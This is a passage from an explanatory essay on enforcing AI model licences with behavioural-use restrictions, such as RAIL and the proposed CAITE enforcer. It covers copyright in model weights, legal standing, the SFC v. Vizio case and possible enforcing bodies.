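# Who should enforce AI licences, and how compliance could be verified

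## AI licences and why they need an enforcer

An AI licence, as the term is used here, is a contract that sets the terms on which a developer lets other people use a model, a dataset or code. It is different from the government permits that some people want to require for building AI, as Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. The licensor grants the licence, and the licensee uses the work under it.

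Many AI licences now forbid particular uses, such as harassing people or spreading false information to hurt them. Such a ban does little if nobody enforces it, and the developer who wrote it often lacks the money, information or motive to do so. Several writers have therefore proposed a trusted enforcer, a body that would police the licences of many developers, but none exists for AI.

### Private law beside public regulation

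Licences belong to private law, which governs dealings between persons, such as contracts and property. Under public regulation, a legislature or agency writes rules that bind everyone in its territory, and officials pursue those who break them. The European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others, is an example. In private law, the rules come from an agreement or from a right that somebody owns, and nothing happens after a breach unless the holder of the right pursues it.

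An AI licence draws on two kinds of private right, copyright and contract. Copyright lets the author of a work stop others from copying or adapting it, and a licence is the author's promise not to use that power against people who keep to the terms. The licence is also a contract, so the licensee makes promises in return. A licensor can therefore bring at least two claims against a violator, which Contractor and colleagues list as breach of contract and infringement of intellectual property. Only someone who accepted the terms can break the contract, but an infringement claim can also be brought against a stranger who copied the model, provided the law grants the developer a property right in it.

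McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, give two reasons to use licences even though legislatures can act. The first is that new models appear every month, while statutes take years. The second is that developers know the weak points of their particular models. A translation system with a high error rate is harmless for holiday reading but dangerous for medical records, and a general statute can hardly draw that line for each model. The second argument has held up better than the first, which was stronger before the AI Act became law. McDuff and colleagues also concede that government is better placed to deal with a new technology in the long run.

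Licensing gives a say only to people who own something worth licensing, and their rules then bind users in countries whose voters had no part in them. Contractor and colleagues nonetheless present it as a way to democratise the definition of responsible use, since any developer can write one for a given system. Some public bodies seem content to let licensors set these rules. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers very open models that carry a "license which does not allow unethical usage".

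### One model in three pairs of hands

These licences rely mainly on two kinds of term, copyleft and behavioural-use restrictions. Copyleft requires anything built on the licensed work to carry the same terms. The classic example is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which Richard Stallman wrote for free software. Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must release the whole program under the GPL, however many times the code has been passed on. Behavioural-use restrictions forbid certain uses. The GPL has none, because free software by definition lets users run a program for any purpose, and many in the open-source movement reject such restrictions for that reason.

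Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) combine the two. Responsible AI Licenses, the volunteer initiative that promotes them, defines them as licences that restrict how people use an AI system and, where they allow derivative works, apply the same restrictions to those works. The best-known example is the research group CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), under which it released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions.

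Suppose a small studio downloads Stable Diffusion, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on comic-book art, and publishes the result. A web company then runs the studio's version on its site and charges customers to make pictures with it.

The developer at the top of this chain gives everyone a free licence to copy, change and distribute the model. In exchange, users accept eleven banned uses. These include breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassing or defaming people, giving medical advice, and making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights.

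The studio's version is a "derivative" under the licence. The studio must include the banned uses in its own licence "as an enforceable provision", pass on a copy of the original licence, mark the files it has changed and keep the copyright notices. It may otherwise set different terms, so this copyleft is narrower than the GPL's: only the use restrictions must carry over into the new licence. The definition of a derivative is wide enough to include a new model trained on Stable Diffusion's output to imitate it, so on paper the studio could not avoid the restrictions by training such a model.

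The web company's customers see only a web page and the pictures, and never receive the model itself. Under older software licences, this arrangement often avoided the copyleft condition. This licence counts a hosted service as distribution, so the company must bind its customers to the same list.

Now a customer uses the page to make humiliating pictures of a colleague. The customer has broken the ban on harassment, and if the company never passed that ban on, it has broken the licence too. The colleague, who suffers the harm, signed nothing. The studio may not know that the web company exists. CompVis has rights in the original model, but its licence has no audit clause that would let it inspect the company's records. The licence does reserve a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this is of little use once the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are on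 someone else's machine. The blog post *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) points out that the licence obliges people down the chain to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them, and leaves unclear who could.

The chain of licences also breaks when somebody leaves the restrictions out. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this happens in more than a third of the steps from a model to an application.

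### How common these licences are

The idea of licensing AI with behavioural-use clauses dates from 2018, and adoption rose sharply with Stable Diffusion and BLOOM, a language model from the research collaboration BigScience. McDuff and colleagues found that in September 2022, 209 model repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, carried a RAIL licence. That was about 1% of the repositories with any licence. The number rose to 4,035 (10%) by January 2023 and 41,700 (24%) by January 2024. Only the permissive Apache licence was more common. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, so the most popular models more often used other licences.

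In 2025 McDuff and colleagues looked at 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Behavioural-use licences covered 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences 61.5%. Those percentages only make sense as shares of the licensed models, which would mean that roughly 78,000 models had behavioural-use licences. Since the 2024 count, less than a year and a half earlier, that number had nearly doubled while the share had halved. The share probably fell slightly more than that, because the 2025 count puts every licence with behavioural-use clauses under RAIL, while the 2024 count kept Meta's Llama 2 licence separate.

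*License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, has the latest figures, from a scan of about 2.9 million models in May 2026. Almost 70% had no licence. Among the rest, the OpenRAIL family, the RAIL licences that allow free reuse, came third after the permissive Apache and MIT licences. More than two thirds of licensed models had terms that the Open Source Initiative approves. RedMonk warns that the labels are unreliable. For example, some developers put an Apache licence on models they trained using Llama, which they have no right to do.

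An enforcer would therefore have tens of thousands of models to oversee, though these are a minority of the total. Some developers have switched between licences with and without behavioural-use clauses. The Chinese company DeepSeek put such clauses on its V3 model, then released its R1 model under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion moved to an open-source licence and later back to a RAIL. McDuff and colleagues read these switches as a sign of uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

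Counting repositories understates the reach of restrictive terms in one respect. *Open Source AI Discovery*, a study in collaboration with the Open Source Initiative, found that the large developers in its sample generally released their biggest open models under custom, restrictive licences and kept standard open-source terms for smaller or older ones. Some of the restrictions it cites apply to large companies or rivals. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and xAI's licence for Grok 2 forbids using the model's output to train rival models. Others rule out a type of use, such as the ban on all military use in DeepSeek's older licence.

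Meta has an obvious commercial reason to watch for large competitors building on Llama without permission. But a developer gains almost nothing from suing someone who used its model to harass a stranger, and it still has to pay its lawyers. Licensors therefore have the least reason to enforce the clauses that protect the public, and in practice AI developers have hardly enforced their terms at all.

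Small developers may also lack the resources to enforce a licence. Contractor and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on a licence to secure responsible behaviour must be ready to go to court or arbitration over it. For their 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had adopted such licences, and one said that even adapting the text was "not our expertise, and would have required resources that we didn't have". Four interviews are weak evidence, but a team without the resources to adapt a licence is unlikely to litigate one. Contractor and colleagues briefly mention a possible solution, which is that the owner "or its designee" enforces the terms. The proposals for a trusted enforcer are attempts to decide who that designee should be.

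### Proposals for a common enforcer

Ivan Vendrov and Nat Kozak made an early version of the suggestion in *A Viral License for AI Safety*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where much of the debate on AI risk takes place. They observe that AI research builds on shared code and, increasingly, on models that others have already trained. If most of that material carried a copyleft licence with safety conditions, they reason, those conditions would probably bind whoever first builds a system with general human-level abilities. The conditions they suggest include an outside audit, a fixed list of safety practices such as attacking one's own model to find its faults, and a review by outside safety researchers before release. A more ambitious clause would make very successful companies share part of their earnings.

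Vendrov and Kozak suggest that a committee of respected people from AI safety and policy decide whether someone has broken the licence. To avoid judging every case by hand, the committee could maintain an automated benchmark, a standard set of tests of whether a system behaves as its designers intend, and run new code against it. Courts would be the last resort, and Vendrov and Kozak call for an organisation with the money to bring lawsuits. For a drastic violation, they raise the possibility that all participants would stop publishing work that builds on the licensed material.

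The benchmark suits some of these conditions much better than others. It could show whether a model resists a known kind of attack, but not whether a customer of the web company in the earlier example had used the model to harass a colleague, because the same model, with the same test scores, can also be used to draw birthday cards. Checking behavioural-use restrictions requires evidence of what people did with the model. One reader of the post raised a related concern that it would be very hard to turn broad principles into terms clear enough for a lawyer to say whether a company was obeying them.

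The fullest proposal is Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE), which Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner set out in *Science* in February 2023. It would use intellectual property to govern AI. Schmit and Wagner explain it for general readers in the Undark article *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*.

A developer can make a model or a training dataset freely available under a copyleft licence with ethical conditions. Besides forbidding some conduct, the conditions might require users to assess and disclose the risks of their applications, label deepfakes, or report bias when they find it. Because the licence is copyleft, the same conditions bind anyone who builds on the work.

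The developer then transfers the power to enforce the licence to a central body, the CAITE host. As other developers do the same, the host accumulates enforcement rights over a growing stock of models and data. Schmit and Wagner describe this as crowdsourcing the enforcement powers from each licence, and they compare the host to a patent troll, a firm that buys patents to make money by suing people who infringe them. A patent troll can profit because it specialises in pursuing claims that individual inventors would not pursue. The host would use the same method for a different purpose, as a "troll for good" that answers to the community of AI developers.

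Once it held the pooled rights, the host could fine offenders, publish guidance on acceptable uses, and warn about or recall harmful models and data. It could also help new ethical standards get adopted. It would encourage whistleblowing and self-reporting, presumably by being more lenient with companies that come forward. Schmit and Wagner imagine government regulators considering a company's CAITE record in their own decisions, so that the scheme would complement public law.

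They describe the host as "quasi-governmental", and its listed powers do sound like an agency's, but it would have only the powers the licensors gave it. A state regulator can fine a company without its agreement, whereas the host could collect a "fine" only if the licensee had agreed to such a payment in the licence or in a settlement to avoid a lawsuit. A recall would likewise require a licence term or a court order.

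The comparison with patent trolls is also inexact, because patents reach further than copyright and contract. A patent covers an invention even when someone else arrives at it independently, so trolls can threaten companies that have never heard of them. A company that trains its own model from scratch, on data from outside the pool, owes the host nothing, so the scheme depends on wide participation. A commenter on *How to troll for good*, a forum post about the *Science* article, feared the opposite problem, that any kind of troll would kill off start-ups while the technology giants survived. The design doesn't rule that out, and the outcome would depend on whom the host chose to pursue.

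Schmit and Wagner say that who would make up the enforcement body and where it would be housed "remain open questions". They leave the choice of ethical standards to a community of people who work on AI or are affected by it.

Two newer licences extend the copyleft idea without supplying an enforcer of this kind. The Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026) propose in *The case for contextual copyleft*, carries obligations from training data to the model. According to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*, a model trained on open-source code under the licence could count as a derivative work, and its developer would have to publish key information about its design and training data. The condition concerns openness, not harmful use, and Shanklin and colleagues hold that complementary regulation is essential because open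 models carry an extra risk of misuse.

The AI Commons Licence is a kit of clauses for the contracts under which companies supply AI as a service. Lenartowicz's *The AI Commons Licence* sorts them into six modules: sharing of gains, transparency, environmental footprint, access, reciprocity and governance. Duties can extend down the supply chain to resellers and up to suppliers. The governance module comes closest to a built-in enforcer. In one example, a housing association buys security cameras with AI, and the contract lets a residents' board decide whether the cameras may recognise faces, call in an outside reviewer, and have features suspended after a serious incident. The board has advantages that a body overseeing thousands of models would lack, because it covers only one installation and its members live there and can see the cameras.

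### The five jobs in "enforcement"

People who call for enforcement usually mean several tasks. Contractor and colleagues tell licensors to ask how they will detect violations, what the consequences will be and which mechanisms are available. Dividing the tasks more finely helps, because they require very different skills.

The case of the humiliating pictures involves five jobs. Someone has to write the terms, which here meant deciding that the licence would ban harassment. Someone has to detect use, which here means discovering that the company's page runs on a descendant of Stable Diffusion. Verifying conduct is a separate job, which means establishing whether this customer made these pictures and whether the company had passed on the ban. If the customer replies that the pictures were satire, someone has to decide the dispute. Finally, someone has to impose a remedy, which might be a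 payment, a deletion or the loss of the licence. The schemes divide these jobs as follows.

| Job | RAIL licences today | Vendrov and Kozak | CAITE, as in Undark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the terms | Developers, often from a shared text | Legal and AI policy experts | A community of developers and affected people |
| Detecting use | Each licensor alone | Nobody named | Whistleblowers and self-reporting; otherwise open |
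| Verifying conduct | Nobody named | Outside auditors and a benchmark | Open |
| Deciding disputes | Courts or arbitrators | Expert committee, then courts | Open, though the host issues guidance |
| Imposing remedies | The licensor, by lawsuit | A dedicated organisation, by lawsuit; a halt to publication | The host, through fines, warnings and recalls |

Writing the terms is the most advanced of the five. Specific groups already look after the main texts. Responsible AI Licenses lists BigScience as the keeper of one OpenRAIL licence, and CompVis and the company Stability AI as the keepers of the Stable Diffusion licence. The licences' content has also been converging. In a 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types and found that almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

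The proposals are least developed on detection and verification. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking adherence were "severely lacking". Software that scans code can help to show that a product contains a licensed component. It is much less useful for showing what the owner does with the product, which is what an enforcer would need to know to apply a ban on harassment.

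## Giving the enforcer a legal right to act

To take a violator to court, an enforcer must show that the licence rests on a right the law recognises, such as a copyright or a contract, and that the enforcer has standing, which is the legal right to bring that particular claim. Software licensors rarely have trouble with the first requirement because copyright clearly covers program code. For AI models, it is unsettled whether an enforcer can meet either requirement.

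### Is there anything to enforce?

Henderson and Lemley (2025) raise the most thorough doubts in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. They argue that model weights and outputs are largely not copyrightable, which makes it unclear whether a developer has anything to license.

US copyright protects original expression by a human author. The engineers who train a model choose its architecture, data and settings, but an optimisation algorithm computes the billions of numbers that make up the weights, and no engineer picks any of them. The expense of training doesn't change this, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not earn a copyright. A similar objection applies to outputs when the model, rather than its user, determines the details.

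A developer's copyright licence has no legal force without a copyright. In the earlier example, if someone strips the licence from the studio's model and posts the files on another site, the web company can download them there without agreeing to anything. If the weights have no copyright, the company also infringes nothing. Copyleft depends on the licence applying to people like this, who never dealt with the developer.

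The developer could still sue anyone who did accept the terms, because a contract needs no property right behind it. Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to cause trouble here too. In the United States, contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act displaces, or "preempts", state claims that are really copyright claims. In 2022, for example, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website that displays song lyrics, that Google had breached the site's terms of use by copying lyrics from it. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court treated the promise not to copy them as equivalent to copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, the social network, against a company that collects data from websites. He reasoned that X was trying to set up a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users.

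Other statutes offer limited help. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act penalises people who break digital locks on copyrighted works, but openly published weights have no lock and perhaps no copyright. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers, but someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine has not accessed anyone else's.

Users regularly break the terms on AI models, yet Henderson and Lemley found that, as of June 2025, no model creator had sought damages or an injunction over it, though some platforms had suspended accounts. A creator may have sued since. The closest case was in December 2024, when Microsoft sued a group that used stolen customer credentials to reach its hosted OpenAI models and make abusive images. But those defendants had got into a service without permission, and Microsoft relied mainly on statutes about computer access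 and similar wrongs. Henderson and Lemley suspect that creators have not sued because their claims are doubtful. The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence for that, since developers have little incentive to sue even on a sound claim.

The best reply to them is that courts enforce contracts over material that nobody owns. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings under a licence that limited buyers to non-commercial use. The listings most likely had no copyright after *Feist*. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings over the internet, and in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) a federal appeals court enforced the licence. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only its parties while a copyright binds everyone. A developer could make the same argument about weights.

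The developer would first have to show that the user accepted the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), another federal appeals court refused to bind people to a software licence they could have found only by scrolling past the download button. Meta makes people accept its licence before they download Llama from Hugging Face, which should be enough. Many other models there don't require this step, so their developers would have a harder time proving a contract.

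Developers may also own other parts of what they release. Copyright covers the source code that comes with a model, and it can cover the selection and arrangement of a training dataset. These rights matter for a body like the one in CAITE, which would police data as well as models. They give less control over the weights, because a user doesn't need the dataset to run them and can often use different software.

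Legislatures could settle much of this. The California AI Transparency Act already requires developers to put certain responsible-use terms in their licences. Henderson and Lemley would prefer statutes that ban harmful uses directly. They see good reasons for many private terms to be unenforceable, because such terms discourage good-faith research, restrict competition and create a kind of ownership that copyright law withholds. They accept that this would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse. They also think courts would be even less likely to enforce terms against building rival models than responsible-use terms, which are the ones a public-minded enforcer cares about.

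### Conditions and covenants

Even if a court accepts that the developer has a copyright in some part of a model, breaking the licence doesn't always infringe that copyright. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission the licence gives, from covenants, which are promises the licensee makes in return for it. A licensee who breaks a condition is copying without permission and infringes the copyright, whereas breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. An enforcer would usually prefer an infringement claim, because it can be brought against people who never accepted the licence and can lead to statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss.

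The leading open-source case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a project that wrote model railway software and released it under the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without the notices that the licence required, including a description of its changes. The trial court thought that Katzer had, at most, broken a promise, but the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, held that the terms were enforceable conditions. The Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2023), from a later case about the GPL, sets out the Federal Circuit's reasons. The Artistic License called its own terms conditions, and it allowed copying "provided that" the user met them, a phrase that usually creates a condition in California contract law.

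CompVis' licence for Stable Diffusion uses the same phrase. People may distribute the model "provided that" they meet several conditions, including passing on the use restrictions. A company that leaves out the restrictions is therefore in much the same position as Katzer.

Breaking the bans on harmful uses may not infringe copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the maker of the online game World of Warcraft objected to a program that played the game automatically, which the game's licence forbade. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held that the ban was a covenant, and that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term has a connection to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Otherwise a software company could turn any conduct into infringement by forbidding it in the licence.

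A behavioural-use restriction attempts the same thing Blizzard did, though for better reasons. So even if copyright covers a model, the enforcer could probably use the copyright only against people who pass the model on improperly. To stop someone from using the model to harass people, the enforcer would need a contract claim.

### Ways to get standing

The simplest way for an enforcer to get standing is to own the copyright. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, has long asked contributors to many of its programs to assign it their copyrights, and it gives them a licence to use their own code in return. An AI developer could assign the copyright in a model to an enforcer in the same way. But a company would hesitate to give away one of its main assets, even with a licence back. Free-software developers have also become less willing to assign their copyrights, and GCC,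 one of the best-known projects to use the system, stopped requiring assignment in 2021.

Most developers would rather keep the copyright and hand over only the power to sue. US law does not allow this, because section 501(b) of the Copyright Act lets only the legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right sue for infringement. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), the Ninth Circuit applied this rule to Nancey Silvers, who had written a television film for a production company that owned the copyright. The company later assigned her its claims against Sony over the film *Stepmom* but kept the copyright, so the court held that she could not sue.

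Righthaven was a company whose business was suing people who reposted newspaper articles. Stephens Media, the publisher of the *Las Vegas Review-Journal*, formally assigned it the copyright in articles, but a separate agreement gave the publisher control over every use of them and left Righthaven with the right to sue and a share of the proceeds. In *Righthaven v. Hoehn* (2013), the Ninth Circuit judged the deal by its substance and found that Righthaven had no standing.

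CAITE has the same problem. Its developers would transfer their "enforcement rights" to the host, but if they transferred nothing else, the host, like Silvers, could not sue for infringement. They would have to give it an exclusive right, though not necessarily the whole copyright. In *Minden Pictures v. John Wiley* (2015), photographers had kept the ownership of their pictures but made an agency their exclusive agent for licensing them, and the Ninth Circuit let the agency sue. Two years later, it held that another photo agency could not sue because its role was not exclusive. Developers could therefore make the host the only body that can license a model to the public. But they would then have to go through the host whenever a customer wanted different terms, which would deter companies that sell commercial licences alongside the free one.

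Giving the host a right to sue is also harder when a model has several owners. The Orange County Superior Court cites a Ninth Circuit decision that a licensee cannot sue unless all the copyright owners have granted it exclusive rights. For a model from a large research collaboration, the host might need a signature from every institution involved.

Contract claims are easier to transfer, because the restriction in section 501(b) applies only to copyright. In *Sprint v. APCC* (2008), payphone operators had assigned their claims for unpaid fees to collection firms, which sued the telephone companies and promised to pass on everything they won. The Supreme Court held that the firms could sue. CAITE's transfer could therefore work for breach of contract even where it fails for infringement. The bans on harmful use probably depend on contract anyway, so the host would lose less under *Silvers*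 than it first appears.

A developer that doesn't want to transfer any rights can appoint the enforcer as its agent, for example through a power of attorney. The agent can investigate, negotiate and instruct lawyers, but the developer is still the plaintiff. The developer has to produce documents and witnesses, and it can drop the case, for example if the violator is a valued customer.

Alternatively, the licensee could make its promises to the enforcer directly. A download page might present a contract with both the developer and the enforcer, and the enforcer could sue if the licensee breached it. This avoids the copyright rules on standing, but the contract binds only people who accept it, so each distributor would have to make its own recipients accept it too. Jewitt and colleagues' finding on dropped restrictions suggests that many distributors would not.

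Finally, an enforcer may be able to sue on a contract between other people, as a third-party beneficiary. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US nonprofit that enforces free-software licences, gives the example of Alice, who agrees to fix Bob's stairs if he pays the fee to her niece Charlotte. If Bob doesn't pay, Charlotte can sue him even though she was not a party to the deal.

California courts apply a three-part test from *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The third party must show that it would in fact benefit from the contract, that a motivating purpose of the contracting parties was to benefit it, and that letting it sue is consistent with the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. In that case, an employee could not sue the payroll company her employer hired, partly because the employer could sue for itself.

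An AI licence could name the enforcer and explicitly give it the right to sue. The GPL has no such clause, and the Conservancy has spent more than five years in court over whether people who receive GPL software can enforce the licence.

### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

The Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio smart TV in 2018 and found that it contained software under the GPL, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026). The GPL required Vizio to supply the source code or offer to do so. The Conservancy asked for the code and was dissatisfied with what it got; PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* (2026) reports six failed submissions of code. In October 2021 the Conservancy sued Vizio in a California state court. It asked for no money, only for "specific performance", meaning an order that Vizio do what the contract requires and give the Conservancy's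 staff the complete code.

The Conservancy sued as the buyer of a television. Copyright holders had brought all the earlier US cases over the GPL, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that the GPL is purely a copyright licence. According to LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* (2022), Judge Josephine Staton disagreed in May 2022 and sent the case back to state court. She thought a right to receive source code looked like "the very opposite" of the exclusive rights in the Copyright Act, which let an owner stop others from copying.

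Vizio then asked the state court to end the case without a trial, arguing again that copyright law preempted the claim. In California, a contract claim survives preemption if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from infringement, such as a right to payment. In December 2023, Judge Sandy Leal found this element in the promise to share source code, since copyright law gives nobody a right to receive code. She followed two federal decisions about the GPL, *Versata v. Ameriprise* (2014) and *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017). Vizio had cited *Jacobsen* to argue that the duty to share code is a condition, so that breaking it is copyright infringement. Leal answered that Jacobsen owned the copyright and had sued for infringement, while the Conservancy wanted only the code.

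By the same reasoning, a contract claim for breaking a ban on harassment should survive, because copyright doesn't give anyone a right to stop harassment. A claim for breaking a ban on copying a model's outputs would be much closer to an ordinary copyright claim.

Vizio disputed only the third part of the *Goonewardene* test. It said that copyright holders could enforce the GPL themselves, and that letting recipients sue could lead to tens of thousands of lawsuits. Leal was unconvinced. She wrote that copyright holders would bear all the costs of enforcement "with no real benefit themselves", so recipients could be sure of getting the code only if they could sue for it. People who want a trusted enforcer for AI make much the same argument about developers. But Leal found only that the Conservancy had enough evidence to need a trial, and did not rule that it was a beneficiary.

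The Conservancy then asked for a ruling in its own favour. In March 2024, Leal confirmed in the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2024) that Vizio's preemption defence had no merit, but she again left the beneficiary question for trial. The main obstacle was free-software organisations' own published statements. The FSF's website advised that "only the copyright holder or someone having assignment of the copyright" could enforce the licence, and the Conservancy's president had written something similar in 2012. Leal had excluded an FSF web page as hearsay three months earlier, but this time she overruled the Conservancy's objections and accepted the FSF's statements as evidence that third-party lawsuits might not fit the parties' intentions.

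In *We Were Wrong About the GPLs*, the lawyer Mitchell traces those statements to an old belief among free-software activists that the GPL is a licence and not a contract. Activists disliked contracts because companies used them to impose increasingly complicated restrictions. The Conservancy's lawyers had to tell the court that guidance published by the FSF and by their own client was legally wrong. Mitchell thought they argued the case better than Vizio's lawyers but would probably still lose. Anyone who writes a new AI licence can avoid this problem by deciding early who may enforce it and stating that consistently in the licence and on the website.

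In December 2025, shortly before the planned trial, the Conservancy added a more direct argument. A menu on the TV said that Vizio would provide source code on request for a fee, and the Conservancy's systems administrator had asked for it in an online chat. The Conservancy argued that this created a contract between itself and Vizio. Vizio (2025) complained that the Conservancy was trying "to change its theory of the case entirely".

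In the Orange County Superior Court's *Tentative Rulings*, Leal sided with the Conservancy on this argument but again refused to decide the beneficiary question. The FSF's executive director had by then declared that third parties should be able to enforce the GPL, but this did not cancel the organisation's earlier statements. A tentative ruling only tells the lawyers which way the judge is leaning before a hearing, as Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) explains.

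Vizio won a separate point later that month. The Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) holds that the GPL version on these TVs does not require Vizio to let people reinstall modified software while keeping the TV working properly. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) says that the Conservancy never claimed this, but still maintains that users should get the scripts that install the software. Leal ruled as she did because the licence text contains no such duty, so an enforcer that sues as a beneficiary should not expect a court to fill gaps in a licence.

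In February 2026, Leal issued a final decision on the Conservancy's motion that was less favourable to it than her tentative one. According to Baker Botts, she sent both the beneficiary argument and the direct-contract argument to a jury. On the direct contract, the parties disagreed about who made the request and when. The timing is a problem for the Conservancy because its administrator said he made the request in April 2023, eighteen months after the lawsuit began. Vizio also said that he had not disclosed whom he was acting for.

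The trial has been postponed repeatedly, from early 2024 to September 2025 and then to 12 January 2026. Kühn (2026), in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*, reports that the judge took the January date off her calendar four days beforehand. The next date was 10 August 2026, but by September the Software Freedom Conservancy had changed it to "late 2026". In early December it still listed the case as ongoing, with no verdict.

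A win for the Conservancy would encourage other third parties to sue, but a California trial court's ruling would not bind other courts. The GPL is also unusually helpful to outsiders because it requires distributors to offer the code to "any third party". CompVis' licence lists banned uses but contains no specific promise to the people those uses would hurt, so someone suing as its beneficiary would have more to prove.

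### One breach, pursued by each route

Suppose the web company downloads Stable Diffusion directly from CompVis and clicks to accept the licence. It then charges customers to make pictures without binding them to the licence's use restrictions, which breaches its duty to pass those restrictions on. The table shows how an enforcer could pursue the company in a US court.

| Route | What the enforcer needs first | What it can claim | Main weakness |
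|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment of the copyright | A signed transfer from CompVis | Infringement, because the duty looks like a condition | The weights may have no copyright |
| Exclusive right to license the model | A signed grant from CompVis | Infringement | The same, and the right must be real, unlike Righthaven's |
| Transfer of claims only | A signed transfer of CompVis' contract claims | Breach of contract | No infringement claim, because of *Silvers* |
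| Agency | A power of attorney | Anything CompVis could claim, in CompVis' name | CompVis must take part and can withdraw |
| Direct contract | The company's acceptance of terms with the enforcer | Breach of contract | Useless against anyone who did not accept |
| Third-party beneficiary | Preferably a clause that names the enforcer | Breach of contract | Untested for AI; without the clause, a long dispute about intentions |

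The contract claim in this example depends on the company having accepted the licence. If the company had taken the model from the studio instead, it might have a contract only with the studio, and CompVis would have no contract claim to transfer. The company could still be sued for infringement, but only if copyright protects the weights. If the complaint were about the humiliating pictures themselves, *MDY* would probably rule out an infringement claim, and the enforcer would need a contract that bound the customer who made them.

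An enforcer would therefore do well to ask each developer to grant it the exclusive right to license the model, assign it contract claims, and name it in the licence as a body that may sue. Naming the enforcer takes almost no effort while the developer is drafting the licence. Adding it later is harder, because people who already have the model accepted the old terms.

### The same enforcer in Germany

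CompVis is based at a university in Munich, and German law would treat its enforcer differently. German authors cannot assign their copyright during their lifetime, so the FSF's method would not work there in its American form. They can grant exclusive rights of use, which allow the holder to sue. German courts also let a person sue in their own name over someone else's right if the owner agrees and the person has their own legitimate interest in the case. A transfer like the one in *Silvers* might therefore succeed in Germany. CAITE's host would have to persuade the court that policing AI licences gives it such an interest, which seems plausible for a body that developers set up for that purpose.

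The German Civil Code also lets the two parties to a contract give a third party its own right to demand performance. German courts have experience with copyleft, too. In 2004, a Munich court upheld an injunction that Harald Welte, who had helped write the firewall software in Linux, had obtained against the router seller Sitecom for breaking the GPL.

Copyright protection for weights is similarly doubtful in Germany, where the law also requires a human creator. The European Union's separate database right protects investment and does not require creativity. It may well cover a training dataset, but it is less likely to cover weights, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that the investment must go into collecting existing material, and training produces new numbers.

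## Choosing the body that enforces

Several kinds of organisation could hold the rights described above. Some already enforce licences for software, music or photographs, and a few US states have begun preparing for officially approved private AI auditors. The candidates differ in who controls them, what they can demand of a violator and how well they have done so far. None of the outside bodies has a record of enforcing behavioural-use restrictions, so most of the evidence comes from licence terms that are easier to check.

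### The developer acting alone

A developer that enforces its own licence needs no transfer of rights, and it knows the model better than anyone else. If it runs the model as a hosted service, it can also review customers' requests and close their accounts without going to court. It gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

But developers have little to gain from a case about harassment, and they have hardly ever taken a breach of their terms to court.

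### Community charities

The best-known outside enforcers of free-software licences are two US charities, the FSF and the Software Freedom Conservancy. A charity has no shareholders to pay and must use its money for its public purpose. The FSF mainly enforces the GPL on programs whose copyright it owns. The Conservancy provides a legal entity for free-software projects and enforces licences for developers who ask it to. In 2015 the two charities published joint principles that commit them to seek compliance, sue only as a last resort, and never put money ahead of compliance.

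Their record is respectable but small. The FSF sued Cisco in 2008, after years of talks about the software in its Linksys routers. Cisco settled the next year, appointed someone to oversee free-software compliance at Linksys and paid the FSF. In 2009 the Conservancy and a developer of BusyBox, a set of small tools found in many routers and televisions, sued 14 electronics companies in one lawsuit, and most settled.

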